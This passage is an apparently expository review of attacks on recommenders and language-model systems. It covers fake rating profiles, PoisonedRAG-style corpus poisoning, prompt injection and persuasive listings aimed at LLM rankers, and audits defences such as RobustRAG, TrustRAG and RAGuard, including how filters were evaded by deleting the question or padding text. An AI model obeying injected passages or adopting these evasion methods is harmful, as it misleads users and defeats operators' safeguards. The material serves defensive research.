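One defence is to look for profiles that don't behave like people. A detector can check each account for signs such as an odd number of ratings or unusual similarity to many other users, or it can look for groups of similar accounts that agree about one item. Mobasher's group trained classifiers that caught nearly all the fake profiles in a test with one fake for every 100 genuine profiles. The filter also removed some genuine profiles, but this raised the average prediction error by less than 0.05 points. O'Mahony and colleagues tested a filter that removes suspicious groups of neighbours while the system makes a prediction. On data with no attack, it raised prediction error by about 10% because it discarded honest users whose ratings happened to differ.

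These results come mostly from tests against known kinds of fake profile. Later researchers built profiles that evaded some of the detectors, and others then built detectors for those profiles. It is uncertain how closely this work resembles real attacks, because online shops are reluctant to reveal what they find.

Another approach, robust estimation, leaves suspicious accounts in place but reduces the effect of extreme ratings. Suppose five honest visitors give a café 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3, an average of 2.4, and two fake accounts each give it 5. The average rises to 3.1. A trimmed estimate that drops the two ratings furthest from the rest brings it back to 2.4, but it would also drop the two 5s if they came from honest visitors. Recommenders that fit a statistical model to the whole table of ratings can apply this idea by leaving out the ratings that the model fits worst.

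Grouping users can also help, with little loss of accuracy. When Mobasher's group replaced individual neighbours with the averages of 30 groups of similar users, fake profiles moved predictions much less, while the normal prediction error rose only from 0.74 to about 0.75. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* reports that nearest-neighbour methods, the family that includes both formulas above, are highly susceptible to manipulation, and introduces methods that are relatively robust. For one class of methods, there is a proof that the distortion an attack causes for a user shrinks as that user rates more products, so people who have just joined get the least protection.

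A site can also limit the influence of new accounts. In 2008, Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, described a limit that rises as an account proves useful. Suppose an account's rating changes a prediction made for Ana. When Ana later rates the item, the system checks whether the change brought the prediction closer to her actual opinion or further away. The harm an account can do on the next item is then limited to

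$$\text{harm}\le\text{net help so far}+\frac{c}{n}$$

Harm means added prediction error, *n* is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and *c* is the limit on their total harm. If *n* is 1,000 and *c* is 10, a new account can do at most 0.01 harm until it has helped someone. However the fake accounts behave, their combined net harm stays below 10. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, not errors it causes later in combination with other people's ratings.

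Honest newcomers start with the same small allowance, so the system ignores some of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that any system with this guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*, because a random guesser can start out lucky and it takes many ratings to tell luck from good judgement. This loss grows slowly, so preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, with *c* still at 10, makes it only about 2.5 times as large. But if an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust system would have to ignore everyone. Checks that make accounts harder to open are therefore useful even if some fakes get through, although they also put off some genuine users.

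Shops can give extra weight to ratings from verified purchases, so that a fake rating needs at least one transaction to get that weight. The rule also gives less weight to honest people who bought the item elsewhere or received it as a gift, and a new product starts with no verified buyers. A transaction doesn't guarantee an honest opinion either, since Lam and Riedl mention eBay members who bought good feedback from other members. For new items, they suggest starting with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. This resembles TrustRank's use of hand-checked sites, and it likewise disadvantages anyone the trusted group overlooks.

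### From simulations to live systems

The figures for predictions and top-40 lists all come from simulations. The researchers added the fake users to a copy of the genuine ratings, so no visitor to MovieLens saw the altered recommendations. After a long-standing user became convinced that manipulation of new films was common on the live site, Lam and Riedl looked for it and found no evidence.

People do manipulate live systems. Resnick and Sami describe a side market in which people could pay to have articles rated highly on Digg, a site that recommended news stories. Such cases show that people will pay for ratings, but not how much those ratings change a system's recommendations. Lam and Riedl recount an experiment with real users which suggests that the effects can reinforce themselves. People shown an altered prediction tended to shift their own rating towards it, and the system may then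 use those ratings as new evidence.

A coordinated campaign doesn't require fake accounts. In 2008, fans of the video game Spore flooded its Amazon page with complaints about its copy protection. They were apparently real people with a real grievance, though their ratings revealed little about the game itself. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) describes users who coordinate their likes, reviews and ratings to steer recommenders, sometimes to promote relevant content or limit harmful material. A detector that looks for accounts acting together may also flag these users.

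Recommenders that use language models can also draw on an item's title and description, which helps them rank new items before anyone has rated them. But the seller usually writes the description, so the system relies on the seller's words instead of a handful of early ratings. A seller could then try to raise an item's rank by rewriting its text, without creating any accounts. Defences that look for unusual raters would not detect this, since the ratings would be genuine. Combining text with ratings may make either one harder to exploit alone, provided that the model doesn't let a persuasive description outweigh poor ratings.

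### TikTok and the Romanian presidential election

TikTok chooses videos for its For You feed largely based on what viewers do, such as how long they watch and what they like or share. Accounts that act together can produce these signals in bulk. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election, and people quickly began to examine TikTok's role.

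Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6, 2024, two days before the planned runoff. The court said one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that bypassed election law and exploited social media algorithms. It also cited campaign money from undeclared sources. The court relied on declassified intelligence documents and did not estimate how many extra views or votes the promotion had produced.

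The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok later that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports how Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the case in October 2026. Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents about massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, which bot networks had allegedly helped amplify. The Commission studied the evidence and questioned TikTok before opening the case. Regnier said the purpose was to make sure that results reflect voters' choices and that platforms do not interfere, not to decide who should have won.

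The proceedings concern whether TikTok met its duties, which does not depend on whether manipulation changed the result. TikTok could have failed to assess the risk properly even if the campaign had little effect, and a successful campaign would not by itself prove a breach. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In an April 2025 report under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, TikTok said that in 2024 it had removed six covert influence networks that specifically targeted people in Romania, according to DailyBusiness.ro. This supports the claim that coordinated accounts were active there, and TikTok is best placed to detect them. But the number of networks does not show how many people saw their videos or how strongly the feed responded to them. Removing a network also does not undo its effects, because real viewers may already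 have liked and shared what it promoted.

By late 2026 the Commission had not reached a decision. In October it was asking TikTok for much more information, and Regnier said that other European elections might provide more evidence. Veridica's *Breaking Fake News*, a Romanian television programme, says that the outcome is still awaited and that the European Parliament continues to argue about the annulment. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the EU told TikTok in November to change its For You feed, but that is a separate matter from the Romanian election.

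The main factual dispute is how much of Georgescu's reach came from coordinated accounts and how much from people who genuinely liked the videos. Lam and Riedl could answer the equivalent question about films by running the same recommender with and without the fake users. A similar test for Romania would need TikTok's records from November 2024 and the version of the feed running then. Even so, it could only estimate how many more people the feed showed the videos to, not how many of them changed their vote.

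## Retrieval databases: the PoisonedRAG experiment and its successors

Fake accounts in a recommender have to outweigh genuine ones because each prediction averages many people's opinions. A document store does no averaging, so a planted text only has to outscore the best legitimate passages on one question, however many other passages the store holds. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted five texts per question in collections of up to 8.8 million passages, and the system gave the false answer they had chosen about 90% of the time.

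### Two conditions for a planted text

The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, such as Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection but cannot read the collection or query the language model. The texts could get in through an edited Wikipedia article, a website that the operator copies, or an employee with upload rights. Zou and colleagues tested both a black-box setting, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, and a white-box setting, where the attacker has its parameters. The white-box setting is realistic when a company uses a retriever that anyone can download.

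For the attack to work, a planted text *P* has to meet two conditions:

$$P\in\mathrm{Top}_k(Q;\,D\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R$$

Here *Q* is the question, *R* the false answer, *D* the honest collection and Γ the set of planted texts. The retrieval condition, on the left, requires *P* to be among the *k* passages the retriever returns. The generation condition, on the right, requires the model to answer *R* when *P* is the only passage it reads. This is a simplification because the model normally reads other passages too, but the researchers reason that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others.

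An earlier attack met only the retrieval condition. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues, in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built meaningless strings of characters that dense retrievers (those that compare embeddings) returned for many unrelated questions. Such a string takes up a place in the results but gives the model no false answer to repeat. Zou and colleagues compared it with their own attack and some partial versions on Natural Questions, with PaLM 2 as the language model:

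| What the planted texts contain | Share of the top five places they took | Questions that got the chosen false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless strings (the 2023 method) | 99% | 1% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false statement, with nothing aimed at the retriever | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 100% | 97% |

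The first two rows show that a text can dominate the search results and change almost nothing. The fourth row is more worrying for an operator, because an ordinary false statement that was not optimized for the retriever took up only about half of the search results but still produced the false answer for 69% of the questions.

### The main results

The researchers chose 100 questions, each with a single factual answer, from each of three public collections. The retriever returned five passages per question. The table gives the black-box results.

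| Collection | Passages | Correct without an attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success (PaLM 2) | Attack success across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% |

The eight models, all now old, were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Vicuna. Knowledge of the retriever helped the attacker little, and in a few cases the white-box attack did worse than the black-box one. The size of the database gave no protection either. In a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, the black-box attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

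A program counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, which slightly overstates some results. When the researchers read the GPT-4 answers on Natural Questions themselves, they counted 92% as successes, compared with the program's 97%.

Of 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, the system retrieved a planted text for only 0.3% of them, and no answer changed as a result. An operator who checked the system's average accuracy would therefore not notice the attack.

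### Five planted texts for five places

PoisonedRAG planted as many texts as there were places. On Natural Questions, the planted texts took 96% of those places, so the model usually had no genuine passages to compare them with. It then answered from the passages provided, as such systems are designed to do. The 97% figure therefore mainly measures how readily a model accepts false passages that all agree, and is much weaker evidence of how it handles conflicting ones. In the shopping experiment by Luo and colleagues, three promotional pages never prevailed against 18 genuine ones.

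Zou and colleagues also varied the number of passages retrieved. When the retriever returned 50, at most a tenth of what the model read was planted, and the black-box attack succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. That is less than half the original rate, but high for so small a share of the evidence. Retrieving 50 passages also costs the operator more, because the model has to read ten times as many per question. An attacker can raise the success rate again by planting more texts.

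The attack was also less effective against an agent that ran its own searches step by step, succeeding 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three collections. Self-RAG and CRAG, two systems that check the relevance or quality of retrieved passages, reduced the success rate only to between 73% and 87%. Planted texts are relevant to the question, so they can pass these checks.

The researchers tried three other defences:

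- **Rewording the question** before the search lowered success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
- **Deleting duplicates** changed nothing, since no two planted texts were identical.
- **Perplexity filtering** discards texts that a language model finds hard to predict, as gibberish is. The planted texts were fluent, so a filter strict enough to catch most of them would also have discarded a large share of the honest ones.

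### Splitting and reranking

PoisonedRAG's collections came in ready-made passages, and the basic test had no reranker. As Nie and colleagues found, the attack mostly fails once a system splits its documents and reranks the results. They explain this by what happens when the system cuts a planted document into pieces. They measure how much of the document's similarity to the question survives in its best piece:

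$$\mathrm{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\; s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

Here *s* is the retriever's similarity score, *D* now stands for a single planted document, and *c* runs over its chunks. A signal retention rate (SRR) of 1 means that splitting the document did not reduce the attacker's signal. With chunks of 128 characters, the median SRR was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.30 and 0.34 for two later attacks. In these tests a chunk needed about 0.70 to do reliably well with the reranker, and all 100 documents for each attack fell short. Attacks adapted to splitting and reranking, however, recover almost completely.

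Even against the older attacks, the protection may be weaker than it looks. A 128-character chunk holds about 20 English words, so it would split PoisonedRAG's planted texts, which were a few dozen words long. OpenAI's default chunk of 800 tokens holds several hundred words and would usually keep such a text whole. A whole planted text states an answer directly, and rerankers give high scores to text that does. Nie and colleagues report attack success only with both chunking and reranking or with neither, so their results don't show how much a reranker helps when the chunks are large.

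### Adding keywords to the search

Hybrid retrieval combines an embedding score with a keyword score such as BM25. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested it as a defence, rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query and then mixing them:

$$\mathrm{score}=\alpha\,\hat v+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b$$

The embedding score is $\hat v$, the keyword score is $\hat b$, and α sets the balance between them. A planted text tuned to the embeddings might score 1.0 on them but only 0.1 on keywords, while a good legitimate passage scores 0.8 and 0.7. The planted text ranks higher on embeddings alone, but with α at 0.5 it scores 0.55 and the legitimate passage scores 0.75.

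Thornton tested an attack that spreads its content over two documents, using a collection of 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. With embeddings alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 trials. With hybrid retrieval, they never both reached it at any of three values of α. When the attack targeted keywords and embeddings together, both documents reached the top five in 20% to 44% of 25 trials, depending on α.

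The study has a single author and small samples. If the true success rate were 6%, fifty failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The adapted attack was tested on only 2,000 documents, where planted texts have far less competition, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The zero result means only that the two documents never appeared together. With embeddings alone, at least one of them had reached the top five in 36 of the 50 trials.

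A second test, on 2,000 Wikipedia articles, makes hybrid retrieval look much weaker. Both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 trials, with or without keywords. Thornton still reports an attack success rate of 0%, because the study counts an attack as successful only if the planted documents also stay out of the results for harmless questions, and they appeared for almost all of those too. That would make them easier for an operator to notice, but hybrid retrieval did not keep them from reaching the model.

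Keyword search probably won't stop PoisonedRAG either, because the attack's planted texts share many words with the question. In the SciFact test by Sung and colleagues, planted documents reached BM25's top ten for every query.

Thornton also put both planted documents, which described ways around security controls, directly into the context of newer language models alongside five harmless documents. GPT-5.3 passed on usable instructions in 7 of 15 scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 14. The choice of model clearly matters, but a model that refuses to explain how to break into a system might still repeat a wrong date.

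### Answering from each passage separately

Improvements to the search are meant to keep planted texts away from the model, while RobustRAG is designed for cases where some get through. In the isolate-then-aggregate method that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, the model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer based on it but cannot influence how the model reads the other passages.

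Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for the question about the museum's Sunday opening time, and two of them are planted. Of the other eight, five give ten o'clock, one gives eleven and two don't mention Sundays. If the possible answers form a fixed list, the system can count how many passages give each one.

| Answer | Honest passages only | Both planted passages say nine | Both planted passages say eleven |
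|---|---|---|---|
| Ten o'clock | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Eleven o'clock | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Nine o'clock | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ten o'clock wins either way. The attacker's best option is to support the runner-up, and that isn't enough. In general, if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the two leading answers among the honest passages, then *k*′ planted passages cannot change the winner as long as

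$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

Here the lead is 5 − 1 = 4, which is more than 2, so the result holds whatever the planted passages contain. If only four genuine passages mentioned Sundays and they split three to one, the lead would be 2. The planted passages could then force a tie, so the result would no longer be guaranteed.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. Each answer counts only once toward a keyword's total, even if it repeats the word. The model then writes a final answer using only the keywords that were kept.

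Xiang and colleagues tested this version on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, using the small model Mistral-7B and ten passages per question from Google Search. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Its certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that for 38 questions they could prove the answer stays correct whatever one planted passage contains and wherever it ranks, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. An ordinary system has no such guarantee for any question.

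The 38% is a lower bound, and actual attacks did much less damage than it allows for. With one PoisonedRAG text among the ten passages, RobustRAG still answered 72% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15%. The ordinary system answered 16% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 80%. Certified accuracy rose to 71% when the questions were multiple-choice and the system could count votes directly, so much of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of combining free text.

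The certificate covers one planted passage in ten. Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages grows and reaches zero at five, the number PoisonedRAG plants per question. At the default keyword threshold, a keyword survives if it appears in at least two of ten answers, so two planted passages that agree can get their keyword into the final step. A stricter threshold would stop them but would also remove legitimate keywords that only a few passages mention.

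RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as an ordinary system. It is also poorly suited to questions that require information from several passages, such as whether a museum opens earlier than a castle when each has its own page. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but did not test this. RobustRAG also did worse on long answers. A language model judge scored the ordinary system's short biographies 78 out of 100 and those from RobustRAG's keyword version 65.

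### Using the order of the results

RobustRAG gives the first and tenth results equal weight. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that this wastes information, because search companies have spent decades making top results hard to manipulate. Its method, like RobustRAG's, starts by generating a separate answer from each passage. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages. The language model then answers from the full text of those passages, which preserves more detail than keywords would.

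Suppose the first, second and fourth results list the museum's opening time as ten, while the seventh, eighth and ninth list it as nine. A plain vote would tie at three each, but ReliabilityRAG keeps the first group, which ranks higher.

With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, ReliabilityRAG scored 76% on RealtimeQA without an attack, and RobustRAG scored 71%. With a prompt injection in the last-ranked passage, ReliabilityRAG still scored 76% and RobustRAG scored 70%; with the injection in the first-ranked passage, they scored 70% and 68%. ReliabilityRAG's biggest lead over RobustRAG was on biographies, where it scored 80 points to RobustRAG's 61.

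Shen and colleagues also prove that the chance of keeping any planted passage approaches zero as the number of retrieved passages grows. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and that the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes. Because the result concerns large numbers of passages, it gives no exact guarantee when only ten are retrieved.

ReliabilityRAG's use of rank makes more sense on the web than in a company's document store. A web page's rank partly reflects links and reputation, which take time to build. In a document store, rank often measures only how similar a passage is to the question, and an attacker can write a passage to be similar. PoisonedRAG's texts rank near the top for this reason, so ReliabilityRAG would break ties in the attacker's favour.

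Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested their own version of the contradiction check against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, with up to five planted texts among ten candidates, the check let through 94% of the planted texts and discarded 46% of the honest passages. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because far more than a fifth of the passages were planted. The method fails when the planted texts form the largest consistent set, which five texts that all agree can easily do.

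### An audit of 21 evaluations

The contradiction check was one of ten defences in Kumar and Sahaym's October 2026 study. Most were filters that examine the retrieved passages before the language model reads them. Published results for such filters are often close to perfect, but the two researchers suspected that this was because the planted texts were easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's public code puts the target question, word for word, into every text it plants, and few genuine passages contain a user's exact question.

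They went through 21 published evaluations of defences to see what each had tested against:

| Planted texts in the evaluation | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contained the target question word for word | 8 |
| Had an unusual length or repeated themselves instead | 5 |
| Used a construction without the question | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from the publication | 6 |

In one of the five evaluations in the second row, every legitimate passage was exactly 100 words long and the planted ones were 119 to 162 words long, so counting words separated the two groups almost perfectly.

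Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use, so readers can't tell how many legitimate passages it would wrongly flag.

To test how much the repeated question mattered, Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from each of PoisonedRAG's own texts for Natural Questions, then ran the filters on both versions. One of the filters was RAGuard, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2025. It compares how predictable the two halves of a passage are to a language model and checks whether the passage's similarity to the question is abnormal. RAGuard discards a passage if any of its three tests gives a value at the far edge of the range for unpoisoned passages.

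| Filter | Planted texts missed, question included | Planted texts missed, question deleted | Honest passages discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6–7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Check for the exact question | 0% | 88.2% | 2–3% |

The last row shows a trivial check that only looks for the user's question in the passage, yet it beat RAGuard on both measures on the standard texts. High detection rates on those texts are therefore weak evidence that a filter can recognise false or manipulative content.

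Deleting the question makes the attacker's texts less likely to be retrieved. In this test, with a collection of about 24,000 documents, the retriever still found 93% of the shortened texts. With search results from the full Natural Questions collection, the number of planted texts in the top five fell from 4.8 to 2.4 per question.

TrustRAG, published by Zhou and colleagues in 2025, held up much better because it checks how similar the retrieved passages are to each other. Its first stage groups the passages by their embeddings and removes those that are too alike, as five texts written to support the same false answer tend to be. A later stage deals with contradictions among the passages that remain. However, honest passages can also resemble each other, and in a collection of financial documents, the first stage discarded two thirds of the honest passages.

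Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's original code on only the top five passages, as the TrustRAG paper does. For 86 of 100 questions all five were planted, and for 84 questions the filter left the model with nothing to read. The filter removed the false evidence, but the planted passages had already pushed the genuine ones out of the top five. Such an attack does harm even if nobody sees the false answer, because the system can no longer use its documents on that question. Against the attack that Nie and colleagues adapted to reranking, a full TrustRAG system still gave the false answer in 68% to 79% of cases.

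The audit used only 40 questions per collection, one main retriever and no reranker. It also tested the researchers' own reconstruction of RAGuard, so the original might behave somewhat differently.

### How a good ranking hides a useless threshold

Researchers often summarize a filter's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen planted text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the filter does no better than guessing. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can't be used to set the threshold that a working filter needs.

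A filter might give honest passages scores below 0.2 and planted ones scores above 0.9, so its developer sets the threshold at 0.5. If someone later plants texts in a different style that score between 0.3 and 0.4, every planted text still scores higher than every honest one, and the AUROC is still 1. But the new texts all score below the threshold, so the filter lets them through.

Something similar happened to a filter that Kumar and Sahaym had trained themselves. In a medical collection, it caught all the planted texts, which were much shorter than the honest documents. When the researchers padded the planted texts to a normal length, the AUROC was still 0.953, but the filter missed 98.6% of them at the threshold in use. It had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the padding lowered the scores of nearly all the planted texts at once.

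A lower threshold can repair part of this damage. If the operator accepts losing 5% of honest passages, the same filter misses 32% of the padded texts instead of nearly all of them. But it is hard to know that the threshold needs lowering, because a filter that catches nothing gives the same output whether or not poisoned texts are present. When the researchers removed both the question and the unusual length, the AUROC fell to 0.503, about chance, so no threshold could have helped.

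RAGuard's failure on Natural Questions was partly of this second kind. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 when the planted texts no longer contained the question. Even with a threshold set to discard 5% of legitimate passages, it would have missed 80% of the planted texts.

### What a builder can rely on

Restricting who can add texts to the store is the most dependable protection, because all of these attacks begin with someone adding one. The restriction has to be nearly complete. Limiting the number of uploads would achieve little, since five texts were enough in a collection of 21 million passages, and Kumar and Sahaym cite later attacks that need only one. The restriction also has to cover automatic imports, because a store that copies public web pages or saves notes from users' conversations accepts text from people who have no account. None of these studies measured how often planted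 texts get past an upload review.

Records of where each text came from help after an attack, because an operator who traces a false answer to one account can remove everything else that account supplied. Source records remain unproven as a way to detect planted texts in advance. Kumar and Sahaym included a trust score for each source, but in their data the source alone identified every planted text, so they don't count the result as detection. A real attacker might use an employee's account with years of honest uploads.

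Using several scoring stages makes an attack harder, because a planted text has to score well on embedding similarity, keyword match and reranking at once. The tests with adapted attacks show that a determined attacker can do this at least some of the time. The stages may be most useful in combination with RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG, which need planted passages to be a small minority. If better retrieval cuts the number of planted passages from five in ten to one, those methods have a better chance of working. Xiang and colleagues recommend defending the search as well for this reason, but they did not test the combination.

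A builder who adds a filter can measure its false-positive rate without planted texts by running it on the store's own documents. This requires more documents than most of the thresholds in the audit were based on. Kumar and Sahaym fitted their thresholds to at most 200 legitimate passages, so a threshold meant to discard 1% depended on the two highest scores. The miss rate is harder to measure because it requires planted texts that differ from the ones the filter's developer used.

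## Language models as rankers: product listings written to win

A text planted in a document store mainly has to resemble the question. Shopping assistants often add a different kind of scoring component, a general-purpose language model that reads seller-written listings for a shortlist of products and decides which product is best.

### Four ways to ask for a ranking

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to rank with a language model. Suppose a shopper wants a quiet kettle and the platform has found 100 of them.

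| Method | What the model reads at once | What it returns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One listing | A relevance score | Often needs the model's internal probabilities, which many providers don't release |
| Pairwise | Two listings | The better one | 100 kettles make 4,950 pairs |
| Listwise | A whole list | The list in order | The model has to write a long answer in an exact format |
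| Setwise | A few listings | The best one | A full ranking takes many rounds |

A sorting procedure can build a full ranking from setwise choices without comparing every pair of kettles, much as a knockout tournament finds a winner without every team playing every other.

Under a keyword score such as BM25, the word "best" in a kettle's listing helps only if the shopper typed "best". A language model responds to meaning, so it can recognise that "barely audible" answers a request for a quiet kettle, but it can be swayed by an unsupported claim that the kettle is the quietest on sale. The model also receives the platform's instructions and the sellers' listings as one stretch of text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish between them.

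### Instructions inside a passage

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of prompt injection against rankers. The first replaces the ranking task with a different one. The second keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the attacker's passage counts as most relevant. They added the injected text to passages the model had not chosen and counted an attack as successful if the model then put the altered passage first. GPT-4.1-mini did so in at least 97% of pairwise and setwise trials.

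Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got broadly the same results, then extended it to more models and four specialised collections on subjects such as biomedicine and fact-checking. They ran 4,096 trials for each combination of model, method, attack and collection. They also measured the damage to a complete search, in which BM25 found the candidates and a language model reranked the top 100. The table gives their results for the attack that redefines relevance, using setwise ranking on TREC-DL 2019, a public set of web search questions.

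| Model (parameters) | Attack success rate | nDCG@10, no attack | nDCG@10, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 71% | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 84% | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 96% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 39% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 91% | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 99.8% | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion) | 5% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

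BM25, the keyword search the models were meant to improve, scored 0.51 on its own. Under attack, every model in the table except Flan-T5 ranked passages worse than BM25.

Larger models were generally more susceptible, probably because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. But in pairwise ranking, the same attack succeeded 75% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and only 3% of the time on the next size up. In a smaller web search test by Qian and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was also less susceptible than the 8-billion-parameter version.

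Averaged over both attacks in pairwise and setwise ranking, the success rate was 3% on Flan-T5-XL, compared with 56% on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 46% on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Flan-T5 is an older model with an encoder, which processes each word of the input using the words before and after it, and a decoder, which writes the output. Most current chat models have only a decoder, which processes each word using only the words before it.

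Yin and colleagues suggest that reading text in both directions helps a model resist attacks, and ordinary ranking quality was only slightly lower. But Flan-T5 could not produce a valid listwise ranking, with or without an attack. The design does not protect every ranker, either. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which injected text raised the scores given by monoT5, another encoder-decoder ranker.

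The falls in nDCG@10 are a worst case because Yin and colleagues altered every irrelevant passage among the 100 candidates, conditions they describe as unlikely in practice. A seller usually controls only one listing or a few.

A high success rate does not always mean a large fall in nDCG@10 either. Attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia, a collection of short descriptions of people, places and things, than on TREC-DL 2019, yet they damaged the DBpedia rankings less. An attack can succeed by moving one irrelevant passage above another, which does not change the ranking quality that nDCG@10 measures. The success rate is therefore a better guide to what a seller can gain, while nDCG@10 better reflects the harm to shoppers.

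### Winning by argument

A listing can also win without instructing the model. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CORE, which adds persuasive text to a listing and revises it based on the resulting rankings. One version reads like a careful analysis that ends with the seller's product, and another like a review by an invented customer who tried several rivals first.

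They used Amazon listings from 15 product categories and always promoted the last listing on the shortlist. With the best version of the text, that listing came first in 80.3% of trials and in the top three in 86.6%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without the text, it never reached the top five, but this was due more to its position than its quality, because the models largely kept the listings in the order they received them.

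Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, ran CORE against the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. They used 480 shopping queries and 96 web search queries, again promoting the last item. Without CORE's text, the target was in the top three for 16.5% of queries. This baseline was 7.1% for products and 63.5% for web passages, so the web passages had much less room to rise. The analysis-style text raised the overall figure to 47.0% and the review-style text raised it to 66.7%. In one case, a car engine hose went from tenth place to first.

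GPT-4o mini is now more than two years old. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on requests for the best restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in a city. They saved the web pages each model found, edited one, and gave the set back to the model. An automated attacker had up to 20 attempts per trial to move a chosen business to first place. It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. The chosen business never came first in 160 runs with unedited pages.

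Only 12 of those 62 successes came on the first attempt, and the other 50 depended on the attacker being able to keep trying. When the researchers replayed each successful page in new sessions, the business stayed first 94% of the time with Haiku 4.5 and 58% with Sonnet 5. They didn't test whether a live search would find the edited page. They used only four queries and two models from one developer, so the results can't show how other models behave, although a separate comparison of search agents covers 13.

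Plain claims worked much better than instructions. In the tests that used every technique, visible claims and ready-made rankings put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions in the same part of the page did so in 2 of 12. The older rankers that Yin and colleagues tested followed instructions most of the time. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that developers have made more progress against instructions than against claims.

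### The same texts, a fifth of the gain

Published success rates for these methods also depend heavily on the test. Nimase and colleagues compared 15 methods on 729 items, mostly products, using the same ranking prompt for all of them and shuffling each list ten times so that position could not decide the result. They measured the gain as

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}}{L-1}$$

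where *r* is the item's rank and *L* is the length of the list. Moving from last place to first gives a gain of 1, and in a list of ten each place is worth 0.11.

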